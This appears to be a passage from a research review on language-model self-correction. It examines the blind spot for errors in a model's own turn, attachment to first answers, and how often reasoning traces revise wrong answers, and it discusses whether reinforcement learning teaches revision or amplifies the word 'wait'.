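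Training seems to have taught these models a way of writing in which they often correct errors, and the template determines whether they write that way. If training had lowered their attachment to their own text in general, the improvement should have remained when the trace was switched off. But Qwen3's developers trained the models further after reinforcement learning to combine the two modes, which may have taught the models to answer directly when reasoning is off. A model without that later training might behave differently.

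Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so ordinary training data contain few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several datasets. The median example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while the medians in two collections of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, which accounts for some of the difference.

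Tsui found stronger evidence by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces from one of those collections, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. The model's blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. After a control experiment with the same data, Tsui attributed much of the reduction in the blind spot to the corrections in the traces.

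DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, which learned from far more traces, had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the ordinary Llama models Tsui compared them with. The 8B version's blind spot rate was only 0.5% on PRM800K-SC but still 49% on the trivial questions.

Tsui's fine-tuning and DeepSeek's distillation both trained the student model without rewarding it, so imitation can remove much of the blind spot for inserted errors. Tsui suggests that reinforcement learning works similarly, by rewarding traces that recover from mistakes. The benchmark compares only finished models, so it cannot test this directly.

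### Hiding or relabelling the first answer

Tsui never told the models that they could change their answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, explicitly told the model that it could, and varied whether it could see its first answer. Their main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 12B. Tsui groups this model with the reasoning models, but in these experiments it answered immediately, without writing a reasoning trace.

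1. Gemma chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city. The wrong options were set so that it would be right about 75% of the time.
2. A second prompt displayed Gemma's answer or replaced it with "xx".
3. The same prompt gave advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. The adviser did not exist, so the experimenters could control what it said.
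4. Gemma gave a final answer, having been told that it could change its mind.

Kumaran and colleagues ran 2,000 questions through each combination of conditions. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time on average when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

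| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The 12% follows from the averages. Excess confidence is the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence it should have had, given its starting confidence and the advice. Blank advice gave Gemma no new information. Its confidence was then almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden, but showing the answer made it too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

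The effect depended on who appeared to have written the answer. When the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer. In a task where the model chose the even number from a pair, they replaced its answer with the wrong one and presented it as the model's own. The model changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it could abandon a plainly wrong answer that appeared to be its own. In another experiment, the questions were about invented cities, and the prompt gave all their latitudes. The model still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (17.2% versus 33.2%), so the effect does not depend on recalling facts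 from training.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses option A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

That is a fall of 0.17. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's changes in response to opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the correct size. In this example, a fall of 2.58 × 0.17 would lower the model's confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch to A. Advice that agreed with Gemma had only 1.1 times the correct effect. When its starting confidence was 0.77, Gemma switched about half the time even if the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance on a two-option question.

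The same model can therefore stick to an answer that appears to be its own and still give way too easily to criticism. A test that includes a challenge measures both tendencies together, so a high rate of changed answers need not mean that the model has found mistakes. Keeping an answer isn't always harmful either, since Gemma's first answers were right about three times in four. Kumaran and colleagues counted changes without separating those that corrected a wrong answer from those that replaced a right one.

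The only model they tested that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers was OpenAI's o1-preview, which they ran on 150 questions per condition. (They also list a "DeepSeek R1", but the model they name is deepseek-llm-chat-7b, an ordinary chat model.) Like the other models, o1-preview kept visible answers more often than hidden ones, but they could not measure its confidence because its internal probabilities were not available. Reasoning training evidently did not remove o1-preview's preference for visible answers. The experiment cannot show whether training weakened that preference, because there was no version of o1-preview without the training to compare.

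Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied how models rate answers, which makes it easier to separate the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of where it appears. They varied whether the answer appeared in the model's turn or the user's, what the prompt said about its author, and whether the model had really written it. The ten models generally rated answers higher when they appeared in the model's turn, especially when the model had written them. Telling the model in the prompt that it was the author made little difference.

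The effect was larger for bad answers than for good ones. When models rated code they had written, they rated a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time if the code appeared in a fresh context, 92% if it appeared in one of their own earlier turns, and 89% if they wrote and rated it in the same turn. Giving reasoning models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Differences in how the labels were used may explain why these results seem to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding. Kumaran and colleagues labeled an answer as coming from elsewhere when the model would otherwise have taken it for its own, whereas the label here attributed text in the user's message to the model. Gemma's answers were also single letters, which give no sign of who wrote them, while a block of code may resemble what the model would write. A label probably matters most when the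 model has little other evidence of authorship.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theory of why writing an error might stop a model from detecting it. At each step of reading or writing, the model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. They treat an error as a small disturbance to this state and ask whether the disturbance grows or fades as the model continues.

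For each step t, a matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in the previous state alters the next one. Multiplying the matrices for all T steps gives a matrix F, which maps a small change at the start of the text to the resulting change at the end. The spectral radius ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes every change fade. If ρ is 1.31, a change in the most affected direction grows to 1.31 times its original size after one application and about 1.72 times after two.

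Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. In their account, a growing disturbance makes the wrong continuation seem at least as probable as the right one, whereas an error from the user enters as text, which the model evaluates against an undisturbed state. They assume that each state is the previous one plus a smooth update, that no single step can amplify a disturbance without limit, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with large blind spots, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with small ones.

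The theory does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In Tsui's benchmark, the experimenter inserts the error as text in both conditions, so the model never generates it. If the error is in the model's turn, the network does the same computation whether the model or the experimenter wrote it. The assumptions also don't establish that a growing disturbance is harder to detect. A larger effect on the state could just as well make an error easier to notice.

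Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. They say that a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the hidden state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They put the effect of "Wait" at about 0.243, above the threshold of about 0.026 for ρ = 0.95, but by their own theory a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove. At ρ = 1.31 the threshold is negative. They call it "vacuous" and say that reinforcement learning must first lower ρ. Tsui's result contradicts this, because "Wait" worked on ordinary models without any training. Their derivation also first requires the effect to be below the threshold and then requires it to be above.

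Their measurements need independent replication too. They describe their improvement over other methods as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers", but that is not evidence that the improvement is real. They also classify a distilled DeepSeek model as trained by reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek trained its distilled models by imitation. The theory is best treated as a conjecture about how errors spread, and it has not been shown to apply to authorship.

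### Attachment, format and missing examples

Some of the blind spot Tsui reports may come from the chat format. A model can stop if its own turn already contains a complete answer, as one did after the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but it has to reply if the same statement is in a user's message, and correcting it is an obvious reply. After "Wait", a model is unlikely to stop, which may explain part of the word's effect. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the author's role from that of the turn's position, and claims only an effect of "conversational role".

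An experiment on the model's internal state supports that claim. Tsui recorded the state of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of an error, both when the error was in the user's turn and when it was in the model's own turn. He averaged the difference between the two states and subtracted a multiple of it while the model processed errors in its own turn. Accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, whereas a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model thus corrected more errors when its internal state resembled the one produced by a user's error. Adding "Wait" barely moved the state in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

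Format explains less of Kumaran and colleagues' result. Their model always replied to a new message that offered it a chance to change its answer. Seeing its earlier answer made the model more likely to keep it, but this effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. This is the best evidence here that apparent authorship itself matters. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier choice as a sign of the evidence that led to it, which would make it count the same evidence twice. The effect therefore need not involve anything like pride in an answer. They tested only a single revision, so the finding does not extend to persistence over several turns.

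The effect may exist because models learn from text in which writers seldom contradict what they have just written. Tsui's fine-tuning results support this, but adding examples of correction does not always help. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into reasoning traces and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks, and models that caught their own error often repeated it. The artificial errors differed from the models' own errors, and correction suffered even when the artificial errors covered the models' own errors well.

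The same difference limits what Tsui's benchmark can show, because the errors in its main test were also inserted. In a separate check, Tsui took errors that three small models without reasoning training had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. Some of these corrections may come from a second attempt with a different prompt, because Tsui did not also have the models try again with the error left in their own turn.

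About nine in ten of these errors therefore went uncorrected even when they appeared to be someone else's. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected its own errors more often than a stronger DeepSeek model did, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. If so, a reasoning model may be unable to recognise many of its remaining errors wherever they appear. Reviewing its answer in a new session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends, would then help only with the rest. That paper assumes that a new session removes the blind spot, without measuring it directly.

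Reasoning models may therefore correct most errors that an experimenter inserts into their turn but still miss the errors they are most likely to make themselves. Wu and colleagues see this as a reason why reinforcement learning, in which the model makes the errors itself, has been more effective than training on artificial errors.

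## Counts of changed answers inside reasoning traces

Several groups have looked for revision in ordinary reasoning traces, where every error is the model's own. They compare the answers the model states over the course of a trace, and find that the answer rarely changes. To judge whether this means that reasoning models are unwilling to revise, we also need to know how many of the first answers were wrong.

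### Extracting and classifying candidate answers

Kang and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to find the candidate answers. The procedure has four steps.

1. The extractor reads the problem and works out what form the answer should take, such as a whole number or a fraction in lowest terms.
2. It reads the trace line by line and records every line that states an answer or comes within one trivial step of it. If the problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, the line "N = 2016" counts as the candidate 16. The extractor does not judge whether a candidate is right, and it records an answer again each time the trace repeats it.
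3. A program compares each candidate with the known answer.
4. The researchers classify each move from one candidate to the next.

| Move | Example, if the right answer is 15 | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 15, then 15 | confirmatory |
| Wrong to same wrong | 12, then 12 | confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 12, then 15 | corrective |
| Wrong to other wrong | 12, then 18 | neither |
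| Right to wrong | 15, then 12 | neither |

Four people examined 426 candidates extracted from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. They saw only the lines the extractor had picked, so their check does not measure how many candidates the extractor missed. Changing the extractor model or the instructions had little effect on where the first candidate appeared in the traces.

### What happens after the first candidate

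Kang and colleagues applied this method to eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Developers had trained four with reinforcement learning and four by distillation. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the easier AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. Each model wrote 3,427 traces, with up to 32 per problem on the smaller benchmarks.

Over 90% of the checks were confirmatory, and in most cases under 2% were corrective. The models spent 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, but their final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than their first ones. In an earlier count, cited in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the first solution was right in over 92% of cases, and later solutions used about 40% of the tokens. The pattern also extends beyond mathematics. *On the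 Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found only one distinct answer in 84% to 89% of traces on a mixture of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

Kang and colleagues also found that six of the eight models stated more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024. The two exceptions, gpt-oss-20b and the distilled Qwen-7B, stated slightly more on AIME 2024. Stating more candidates doesn't necessarily mean checking more. Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,300 tokens after its first candidate on MATH-500 and about 3,700 on AIME 2024, so it checked its answers to the harder problems at greater length but restated them less often.

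### How many of the answers needed changing

A good checker should confirm a right answer, so the share of checks that confirm an answer depends heavily on how often the first answer is right. Suppose a model writes 200 traces with five checks in each, and that 80% of its first answers and 82.5% of its final answers are right. The number of wrong answers falls from 40 to 35. That net drop of 5 is 12.5% of the initially wrong answers, but only 0.5% of the 1,000 checks.

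A perfect checker would repair all 40 wrong answers at the first check and then confirm the results, so 4% of its checks would be corrective and 96% confirmatory. A model whose checks are over 90% confirmatory could therefore be repairing almost none of its wrong answers or all of them. In the published figures for DeepSeek-R1-0528, about 88% of first candidates were right and the model made about 3.2 checks per trace, so only about 4% of its checks would have been corrective even if it had repaired every wrong answer at the first check.

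The gain in accuracy is more informative when divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. This net repair rate is lower than the true repair rate if the model also turns some right answers into wrong ones. The table below shows the net repair rate for some of Kang and colleagues' accuracies, which are in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Final answer | Net repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
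| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2024 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 52.1 | −3% |

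Averaged over the five benchmarks, the eight models had net repair rates between 7% and 19%. They seem to have repaired many of their wrong first answers on MATH-500 and hardly any on AIME 2024. This may be because the models correct the mistakes they can detect, and can detect fewer of them on hard problems. Simple attachment to their first answers is a less likely explanation, because it should affect easy problems too.

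But the high rates on MATH-500 may be partly due to extraction errors. The human annotators rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the model appears to start with a wrong answer and then repair it. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first candidates on MATH-500 were wrong, so a few such mistakes could account for much of the apparent repair.

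Another experiment by Kang and colleagues provides a partial check on the trace count. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, a loss of 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points the model gained after its first candidate in the trace count. The two results match less closely on individual benchmarks. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH-500, where the count showed a gain of 5.2, and by 4.2 points on AIME 2024, where the count showed a gain of 0.4. The detector may have stopped some traces in the wrong place, but the mismatch is a reason to trust the averages more than the figures for any single benchmark.

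### Why models make checks that change nothing

If most checks confirm an answer that was already right, it should be possible to remove many of them without losing accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They use the term "self-affirmation reflection" for a redundant step that affirms what the model has already written, usually after correct reasoning. A language model identified these steps in traces from a small distilled model, with 80.6% accuracy against labels made by hand.

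The first word of a self-affirming step, often "Wait", tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflective steps. When Liu and colleagues resampled the text from that point, the model sometimes started a check and sometimes carried on or stated its conclusion. They set the probability of "Wait" to zero whenever it was already low. This shortened traces by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with nearly the same accuracy. It also blocks some useful checks, but the model can still begin those with another word.

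Many confirmatory checks thus start at a point where the model was almost as likely to move on. This makes the number of checks a poor measure of how uncertain a model is about its answer, and removing a check that would have confirmed a right answer does not make the model less likely to revise a wrong one.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, extended the count to checks of intermediate results, using four reasoning models on mathematics problems. They report that 85% to 95% of these checks confirmed the result. A human annotator also labelled 1,000 reflective steps and found 54 corrective checks, 428 confirmatory checks and 518 changes of strategy. By these labels, 11% of the checks corrected something. The changes of strategy were not checks of a result, but some may have abandoned a mistaken line of reasoning.

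The confirmatory share is hard to interpret because the instructions for the researchers' automatic labeller class a check as "unsuccessful" both when it confirms a right result and when it fails to notice a wrong one. The share therefore combines good checking with persistence in an error. To measure the repair rate, the researchers would have had to record whether each result was right before the model checked it.

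### Revision before the first candidate

Kang and colleagues count changes only after a model states its first candidate answer, so they miss every mistake it fixes before then. If a model tries three methods, abandons two and then states the right answer, it has revised its work twice, but they record only a correct first answer.

This earlier revision seems to be common. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled the role of each step in 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models. The traces covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debates on topics such as whether to prohibit flag burning. They averaged 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer.

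They also looked at models' explicit corrections of their own earlier steps. A judging model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct, so the corrections improved the reasoning on average, although many of the original steps were apparently already right. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps did not contribute to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels for the links between steps agreed only moderately with those of independent human labellers. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* likewise found that the four reasoning behaviours it tracked typically appeared before the model committed to an answer.

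Another way to study this part of the trace is to interrupt the model at regular points and make it answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) did this after each reasoning step on multiple-choice questions. In about half of the examples, the model gave the same answer at every point as it did with no reasoning. In the other half, the answer changed, usually only a few times. A forced answer may be a guess that the model would not have stated unprompted, so a change does not always mean that it gave up a position. Even so, changes are much more common when counted from the start of the trace than from the first candidate answer.

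### How often models lose a right answer

Changes after the first candidate answer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in each trace with the later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Depending on the model and benchmark, 13.0% to 21.2% of the cases they list went from right to wrong, and 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right. They conclude that the first solution is usually the best and that models should discard the rest.

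These percentages exclude cases in which both solutions were right, so they greatly overstate the risk that a right answer will become wrong. If such cases made up half of the total, for example, the 21.2% would fall to 10.6%. Calculating the break rate requires knowing how many of these cases there were. The published figures do include every case that started wrong, so they are enough to calculate the repair rate, which is between 1% and 8%.

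The omission does not explain the whole disagreement. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Jiang and colleagues list almost three times as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, yet Kang and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after the first candidate. The two groups may have counted different things, since a later solution can be wrong even if the model returns to the right answer before it finishes, and Kang and colleagues' accuracies depend only on the final answer.

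Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the loss of right answers more directly. They interrupted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B every 512 tokens to get an answer, and selected 379 points at which that answer was right, without looking at how the original trace ended. They then had the model continue four times from each point. The continuations ended with a wrong answer 3.6% of the time on average, and all four ended with the right answer at 348 of the 379 points. A few problems accounted for most of the losses.

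The share of complete traces that had a right answer early but ended with a wrong one was also low, at 1.9% for Qwen3.5-2B, a model released in 2026. The study used small models and only math problems, so it does not rule out larger losses on science questions. For math, though, it is stronger evidence than a count of later solutions, because it tracks right answers specifically.

Zhou and colleagues also explain how longer reasoning can falsely appear to make answers worse. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5B model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, even though it rose by 8.5 points in the traces that stayed unfinished throughout. Traces with right answers tended to finish early and drop out of the average, which lowered it by 16.8 points. Comparisons between early and late answers are reliable only if they use the same traces for both.

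### Training on traces with more checks

If checks after the first candidate answer add so little, it is unclear why models learn so much from traces full of them. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues took two models that had not had reasoning training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fine-tuned them on traces cut at different points.

The researchers started with traces from Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had Qwen3-8B write a final answer from there. Less than 0.5% of these final answers differed from the candidate at the cut. This gave six training sets, one for each cutting point, which the researchers reduced to 28 million tokens each so that the sets with longer traces did not contain more text. The set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems,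 and the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

The models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first, despite seeing half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and changes after the first answer for only 0.3. The models also checked at much greater length, writing about 5,600 more tokens per trace after the first candidate. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer training traces show the model several ways to solve each problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first attempt.

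The split was less extreme when the traces came from DeepSeek-R1. The total gain was then 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from better first answers and 1.15 from later changes. Later changes therefore made up about 30% of the gain instead of 7%.

Kang and colleagues say that all the training traces, including those cut at the first candidate, solved their problems correctly. The checks in the longer traces must therefore have mostly confirmed right answers, leaving the students few examples of a wrong candidate being replaced. This is another reason not to expect much improvement in repair.

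Kang and colleagues supplied such examples in a second experiment. For each of about 6,000 problems, they collected one trace that moved from a wrong candidate answer to a right one and another in which every candidate was right. They varied the share of problems with the first kind of trace from none to all, and measured how often a right candidate immediately followed a wrong one. This rate is calculated only over wrong candidates, so a large number of right answers does not lower it.

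With no corrective traces, the rate was 5.0% for the Llama model and 4.1% for the Qwen model. With only corrective traces, the rates were 5.3% and 3.6%. Accuracy also hardly changed. The students had learned to write long checks, but imitating thousands of repairs had not made them more likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Both experiments used only imitation, so they do not show what reinforcement learning would do.

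## Comparisons of models before, during and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might change revision in ways that imitation does not, because it rewards or penalises the model's own traces. Researchers test this by comparing checkpoints, or saved copies of one model, from before, during and after training. Most of these studies count signs of reflection or changes of strategy, and few count corrected answers.

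### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model to revise comes in large part from R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and prompted it to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags, without mentioning checking.

The best-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from an intermediate checkpoint. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returned to the original equation. The published example ends soon afterwards, with the model repeating its first step of squaring both sides. It shows the model restarting the problem but doesn't show a corrected answer.

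The paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, presents this as evidence that a model can develop advanced strategies on its own, given the right incentives. It reports that reflection and the search for alternative solutions emerged without explicit teaching and significantly improved the model's results. A rise in the use of "wait" does not establish that reflection emerged this way or that it improved the results.

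The growth in R1-Zero's traces is weak evidence too. DeepSeek capped traces at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that, and both length and accuracy jumped when the cap rose. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to another cause in GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used. In its usual form, GRPO divides each trace's contribution to the update by the trace's length, so training discourages long wrong traces less than short ones. If two wrong traces of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token in the short trace receives a push of −0.001 and each token in the long one only −0.0001.

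Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's traces still grew while reward was rising, but they did not keep growing in the same way once reward levelled off, and its wrong answers were much shorter than under standard GRPO. So some of the extra length comes with better results, and some is a side effect of the algorithm. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* omits the division by length, so it is uncertain how much this bias affected R1-Zero.

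### Reflection in base models

DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced a fair amount of reflection before reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero, which suggests that the training did not create the behavior. Liu and colleagues ran the base model on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt and looked for reflection with both a keyword search and a language model. When asked about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. Nearly all of the six base models in the study showed some reflection.

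Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model on the same questions. But Liu and colleagues found that its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than its answers without reflection. That comparison cannot show that reflection is useless, since a model may reflect more on questions that are hard for it.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites several other groups that also found reflective behaviour in models before reinforcement learning, including Shah and colleagues in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) and Gandhi and colleagues in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen gained more from reinforcement learning than Llama did until they primed Llama with examples of backtracking. They attributed the difference to reflective behaviours.

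Liu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, but improved it much more after additional pretraining on mathematical text. That text may have taught the model mathematics, a habit of checking its work, or both.

A model can also revise without using the usual words, such as "wait", so studies of those words and studies of revision measure somewhat different things. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) adapts Gandhi and colleagues' categories and counts backtracking only if the model identifies an error and explicitly revises its method. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes Xie and colleagues' replication of R1-Zero's training, in which the model came to correct itself in complex ways but never announced an "aha moment".

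### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues measured how often 120 models and checkpoints wrote "wait" in sampled answers to MATH-500 problems. They counted a model as using "wait" if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, on a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
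| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model that lacks the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training on a base model that uses the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 runs in the first row raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, rose from 10.8% to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it.

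Much of this gain may come from the model learning the expected format. In Kou and colleagues' run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0%, but Liu and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning the model could solve 69.0% of MATH-500 with no prompt template and none with the R1-Zero template. A before-and-after comparison can therefore overstate the effect of training when the first prompt suppressed an ability the model already had. Even so, the runs show that a model can improve a great deal on this measure without learning to write "wait".

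OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, which makes it possible to trace when "wait" becomes common in a model's output. The 7B model wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning directly on the finished base model then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own recipe, which omits a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the rate fell slightly over 400 steps, whereas it rose by more than half over the same number of steps in the released run.

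They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it wrote the word zero times in about three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control run with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so the limit alone does not explain why the word disappeared. In these traces, however, "Wait" may have been mere decoration on correct steps. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can remove an unhelpful verbal habit, but not that it removes useful checks.

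The two bodies of evidence are consistent, because R1-Zero's base model already wrote words such as "wait", and reinforcement learning can make an existing word much more common. The "aha moment" is therefore better described as reinforcement learning amplifying a behavior the model had already learned from text.

### Reactions to the same error before and after training

To test whether revision words had become more informative and not just more common, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 checkpoints a series of correct solution steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. They recorded whether each checkpoint wrote a revision word within the next two sentences.

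Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. To measure how well the word separates errors from correct steps, Kou and colleagues used a statistic from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of errors followed by the word) − z(share of correct passages followed by the word),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Before training, d′ is −0.07 − (−0.85), or about 0.77 before rounding. After training it is 0.63 − (−0.66), or 1.29. The model became more likely to write "wait" everywhere, but the increase was much larger after errors.

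This supports the hypothesis that training makes a model less likely to stick with its earlier output. Kou and colleagues gave both checkpoints the same errors, so better first attempts cannot explain the difference. Reactions to correct steps also rose much less than reactions to errors. However, they counted the start of a possible revision as a reaction, and a model that writes "wait" may still keep the error. They also tested only arithmetic errors that they had inserted.

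The effect depended on the kind of training. In another version of OLMo-3, where reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning and preference training, d′ for any revision word rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Where reinforcement learning started from the base model, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09. Earlier fine-tuning may supply most of the sensitivity that reinforcement learning would otherwise add. Each series is a single training run, so chance could account for part of the difference.

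Ordinary traces can also contain a high share of confirmatory checks even when sensitivity to errors has improved. If one passage in twenty contained an error, then at the measured rates about 11% of "waits" before training would follow an error, compared with about 13% after training.

### Changes of strategy during training

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for larger changes, in which a model abandons one strategy for another partway through a trace. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces from checkpoints 50 steps apart. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on all three tasks and the two larger ones only on mathematics.

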